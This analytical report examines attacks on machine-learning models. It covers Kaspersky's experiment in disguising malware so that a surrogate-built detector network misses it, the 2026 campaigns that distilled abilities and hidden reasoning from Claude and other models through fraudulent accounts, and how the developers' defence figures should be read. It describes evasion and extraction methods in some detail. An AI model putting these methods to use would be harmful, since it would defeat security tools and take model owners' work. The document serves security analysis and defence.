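Developers face fewer obstacles than outsiders when they test their own models. The antivirus company Kaspersky attacked a model much like its own and published the results. PromptRiskDB dates the exercise to June 2021.

### Kaspersky's attack on a malware detector

In *How to confuse antimalware neural networks*, Kaspersky researchers describe attacking a neural network they had built to resemble the one in the company's product. They trained it on about 300 million program files, half of them malicious. When set to raise no more than one false alarm per 100,000 harmless files, it caught about 60% of malware.

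Kaspersky's researchers considered three kinds of attacker. The first gets white-box access by taking apart a detector that runs on customers' computers. The second, a gray-box attacker, targets a network on the company's servers, but the customer's software still computes the features and sends them in. This attacker can find out what the features are and get a verdict on any file by scanning it. The third attacker can only submit files and doesn't know the features. The researchers judged this attack the hardest and didn't try it.

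The attacks only added material to a malicious file, because removing any could break the program. With full access to the network, they hid about 89% of the malicious files it had caught. If every malware author did the same, the network's detection rate would fall from 60% to about 7%. The researchers also looked for a single addition that would disguise any file, but the best candidate worked on only 17%, and a small set of them on 25% to 30%. An attacker therefore has to tailor the addition to the file, and needs some model to design it with.

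For the gray-box attack, the researchers trained stand-in networks of various sizes on files the original had never seen. They labelled the files with either the original network's verdicts or those of the full antivirus product. Attacks planned on the stand-ins worked about as well on the original as the white-box attack had, and sometimes better, but took more steps. Knowing the features and being able to scan files was therefore nearly as useful as having the network itself.

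This is good evidence that a surrogate can expose a real weakness, but it doesn't show how easily an attacker could build one. Kaspersky set no limit on queries and didn't report how closely the surrogates matched the target model. For text strings, the researchers changed the file's feature record without writing a matching string into the file, a shortcut they report made almost no difference.

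Training a second network on the first one's scores failed as a remedy, and so did adding random material to the training files. A third remedy did somewhat better. It scores the same file several times with random parts of the network switched off, and flags the file if its scores vary unusually. This caught half of the altered files while flagging about 10% of unaltered ones. But the unaltered files were malware too, so the test doesn't show how many harmless files the method would flag. Kaspersky normally tolerates one false alarm per 100,000 harmless files.

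The fourth remedy is a monotonic network, in which adding anything to a file can only raise its malware score. This would block the attack by design, although Kaspersky reports no trial of it. The network could never treat a string as a sign that a file is harmless, so it would lose some useful evidence.

Kaspersky also says, as Proofpoint did about its email filter, that fooling one model isn't enough because the product has further layers. That is plausible, but the exercise didn't test altered files against the whole product. Alexey Antonov, Kaspersky's lead data scientist, says on the company's website that there is still no universal protection against such attacks.

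### The 2026 distillation campaigns

Kaspersky's attacker wanted to evade a model, while the large campaigns that AI developers reported in 2026 were attempts to acquire a model's abilities.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*).

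| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, and rewritten answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, vision and the use of software tools, and later Claude's reasoning |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |

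MiniMax accounts for about four fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1%. But the number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value. DeepSeek used Claude partly to grade answers, and a laboratory can use such grades to reward its own model for success as it practises tasks, a method called reinforcement learning.

The accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, so a lender's limit of 1,000 queries per customer wouldn't have stopped the average account. Throttling has this weakness when it isn't combined with strong authentication.

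Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with high confidence from network addresses, technical records of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It also says it matched some of those records to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The post doesn't include the records, so outsiders can't check the attribution, and it includes no response from the three laboratories.

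OpenAI and Google made similar accusations at about the same time. Google's example, as Lawfare reports, involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

In September, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had accused. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says the six companies took billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness". It lists software engineering as a target for most of them, along with mathematics for Moonshot, customer-service dialogue for Alibaba, and legal and creative writing for DeepSeek.

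Some details in the agencies' advisory can't be right as written. The agencies say DeepSeek used several US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. R1 came out in early 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or they may have merged lists from different periods. The error doesn't refute the general accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory for which US models were used to train which DeepSeek models.

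The agencies' strongest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale can't establish it. DeepSeek's technical report says the main stage of V3's training used 14.8 trillion tokens, so a few billion tokens of collected answers would be a tiny share. Those answers could still matter a great deal, because the later stages that teach a model to reason and use tools need much less data. To find out how much they matter, someone would have to train the same model with and without them.

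On 30 September, OpenAI described another campaign in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. OpenAI says the operators were after protected reasoning, the working a model produces on the way to an answer, which customers don't normally see. It first saw the activity in early July. The operators did not get into a database or gain direct access to customers' stored conversations. OpenAI calls the activity "consistent with" distillation. The caution is appropriate, since a provider sees the requests and answers but not what anyone does with them afterwards.

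### How serious the copying is

In April, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science and technology adviser, wrote that the copiers can't reproduce the full capabilities of American models and instead make similar ones to sell more cheaply, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He also said that the copiers can strip out safety measures. Anthropic makes the same argument and gives Zhipu (also called Z.AI) as an example of a company that distilled American models' cybersecurity abilities.

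Commentators also disagree about whether "attack" is the right word. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that the companies had judged the activity a breach of their terms of service, which is a contractual violation. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, written by a developer of the open Olmo models, which themselves learned partly from closed models, calls distillation from closed models standard industry practice and a long-standing grey area. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, asks policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict anything.

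None of this makes fraudulent accounts acceptable, but it does mean an owner should read the sixteen million exchanges as a measure of the copiers' effort rather than their gain. The gain is how much better their models are than they would have been without the copying, and nobody outside those companies has measured it.

### What the developers' defence figures measure

The obvious way to test a defence against distillation is to train a student model on what a copier could still collect, then measure how well the student performs. The figures that Anthropic and OpenAI led with in autumn 2026 measure an earlier stage of this process.

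Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence suggesting that new methods have cut the data harvested by about 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the more exact measure, a 10- to 100-fold drop in the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract.

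That number can include only the distillers Anthropic knows about. If half of them moved to accounts it hasn't detected, the number would fall by about half even though the copying continued. They could also move to a competitor with weaker defences, as Anthropic itself warned, according to 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

Anthropic did train student models, but for a different comparison. 许 reports that a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, while a student trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. The 8.6-point gap is a good reason to hide the full reasoning, but a copier who gets only summaries may still end up with a capable model. The report doesn't give the student's score before training, so it's unclear how much of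 the 71.8% came from Claude.

OpenAI measured how often attacks succeed in its own tests. Its November post, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, treats resistance to extraction and the detection of campaigns as separate measures of progress. In the best-known result, the success rate of attempts to extract the reasoning behind earlier requests fell from 54.0% on GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. Both figures are averages over the company's internal tests, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). A machine-written news brief, DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), adds that the rate for reasoning about the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, and that OpenAI used six attack models.

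A fall from 54.0% to 0.2% means that an attacker needs about 270 times as many attempts for each success. Whether that is enough protection depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. If a campaign as large as the one Anthropic reported used all 16 million exchanges for extraction, it would collect about 8.6 million pieces of reasoning at the old rate and about 32,000 at the new one. OpenAI would probably close many of the accounts before the campaign finished. But we can't tell from a success rate whether 32,000 pieces are too few to train a useful student model.

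The average also depends on which attacks OpenAI tried. An attacker who studies the new defence may do better than 0.2%, as happened when Magara and colleagues adapted their attack to a service that withheld its LIME thresholds.

OpenAI also trained student models. O'Shei reports that students trained on exact reasoning did better on coding and defensive security tasks than those trained on summaries, even after a little reinforcement learning. Again, the experiment compares two kinds of training data and doesn't measure what a student could learn from the answers GPT-6.2 Astra still returns.

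Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) directly challenge both companies' approach in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They object that researchers usually test a defence immediately after distillation, as if the copier would then stop training. They found that some defences that looked effective at that point failed once the student model underwent reinforcement learning. Simple attacks using data easily obtained from current services improved the student's reasoning as much as attacks that extract the full hidden reasoning.

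If that holds generally, a 99% cut in stolen reasoning might barely affect the final copy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's result, in which students trained on exact reasoning kept their advantage after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's students received only light reinforcement learning, which may explain the difference, or the effect may depend on the task. A developer could test this by training two students, one on the data a copier could collect before the defence and one on the data a copier can collect now, and then giving both the full course of reinforcement learning. A third copy of the student, trained on neither dataset but given the same reinforcement learning, would be the baseline.

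The defences have drawbacks for honest users. 许 reports that Anthropic's filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests, which could still be up to 1,000 in every million innocent ones. O’Shei objects that customers need to see a model's reasoning to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

The three US agencies also advise developers to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation. In the laboratory benchmark by Liu and colleagues, such defences made little difference to the copies. They could also ruin an honest audit. An auditor who trains a surrogate sends many systematic queries, as a copier does, and wouldn't know that the surrogate had learned from altered answers. An owner who follows the agencies' advice should exempt approved testers from these defences.

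### The attacks that are missing

All the real campaigns described here were detected, and someone decided to publish them. Toner specifies in testimony that the reports cover attacks that the companies detected.

Large, clumsy campaigns are easier to detect. Anthropic looks for huge volumes of repetitive requests concentrated on a few valuable abilities. Copying the German credit tree took 1,150 queries, so 16 million queries would be enough to copy it about 14,000 times. An outsider who copied a lender's model this way over a few weeks might never appear in any report. Karchmer's theorem implies that, for some models, a careful copier could evade any efficient monitor.

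Publication depends on what the publisher has to gain. Anthropic uses its February findings to argue for limits on exporting advanced chips to China, and Kaspersky ends its account by recommending its own layered approach. That doesn't make their findings false. But a bank that discovered its credit model had been copied would have little reason to announce it, and a company whose own test went badly would have good reason not to publish the result.

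These reports therefore don't show how common large-scale copying is. The three accused laboratories might be all the large-scale copiers of Claude or a small fraction of them. The reports also don't show that attackers seldom build surrogates to plan evasion. The 2026 campaigns aimed to acquire abilities, which takes a lot of data from the provider, whereas planning an evasion on a surrogate happens mostly offline, where the provider can't see it.

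### What practitioners say they do

Surveys can reach companies that have no tests or attacks to announce. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations. Asked which attack would hurt them most, the organisations named corrupted training data most often and model stealing second. But 25 of the 28 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, so probably few were equipped to test for model stealing.

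Twenty-eight organisations is a small sample. Even if the researchers had picked them at random, the share of all organisations with the right tools could have been anywhere from about 2% to 28%. People who agree to an interview about security are probably more interested in it than most, so the true share would be lower than the sample suggests. The interviews also predate the commercial chatbots that the 2026 campaigns targeted.

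Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023). Organisations that had faced threats, or expected to become targets, had put more defences in place. The researchers found nothing that predicted which organisations would be exposed. In a later survey of 271 practitioners, for the paper on practical threat models, the same team found that researchers often assume attackers have information that real attackers seldom have. This supports testing with a realistic surrogate before assuming that the attacker has full access.

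Like the incident reports, the surveys can cover only the attacks that organisations noticed. Their questions are also about security in general, so an owner can't use them to find out how many competitors have trained surrogates of their own models. A better survey would include questions about whether the organisation had tried to copy its own model from outside, how many queries it used, and what it changed as a result.

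### What NIST and the EU ask for

NIST's 2025 taxonomy is voluntary guidance that defines attacks, including model extraction and membership inference, and describes defences and their limits. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding. It requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, security measures must prevent, detect and respond to corrupted training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The Article doesn't mention surrogates or set a fidelity threshold, but a white-hat exercise is one way for a lender to gather evidence that it complies. The Act as passed in 2024 applies these duties from 2 August 2026 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety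 approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. A lender needs to confirm which dates are in force, because the duty already applies under the original ones.
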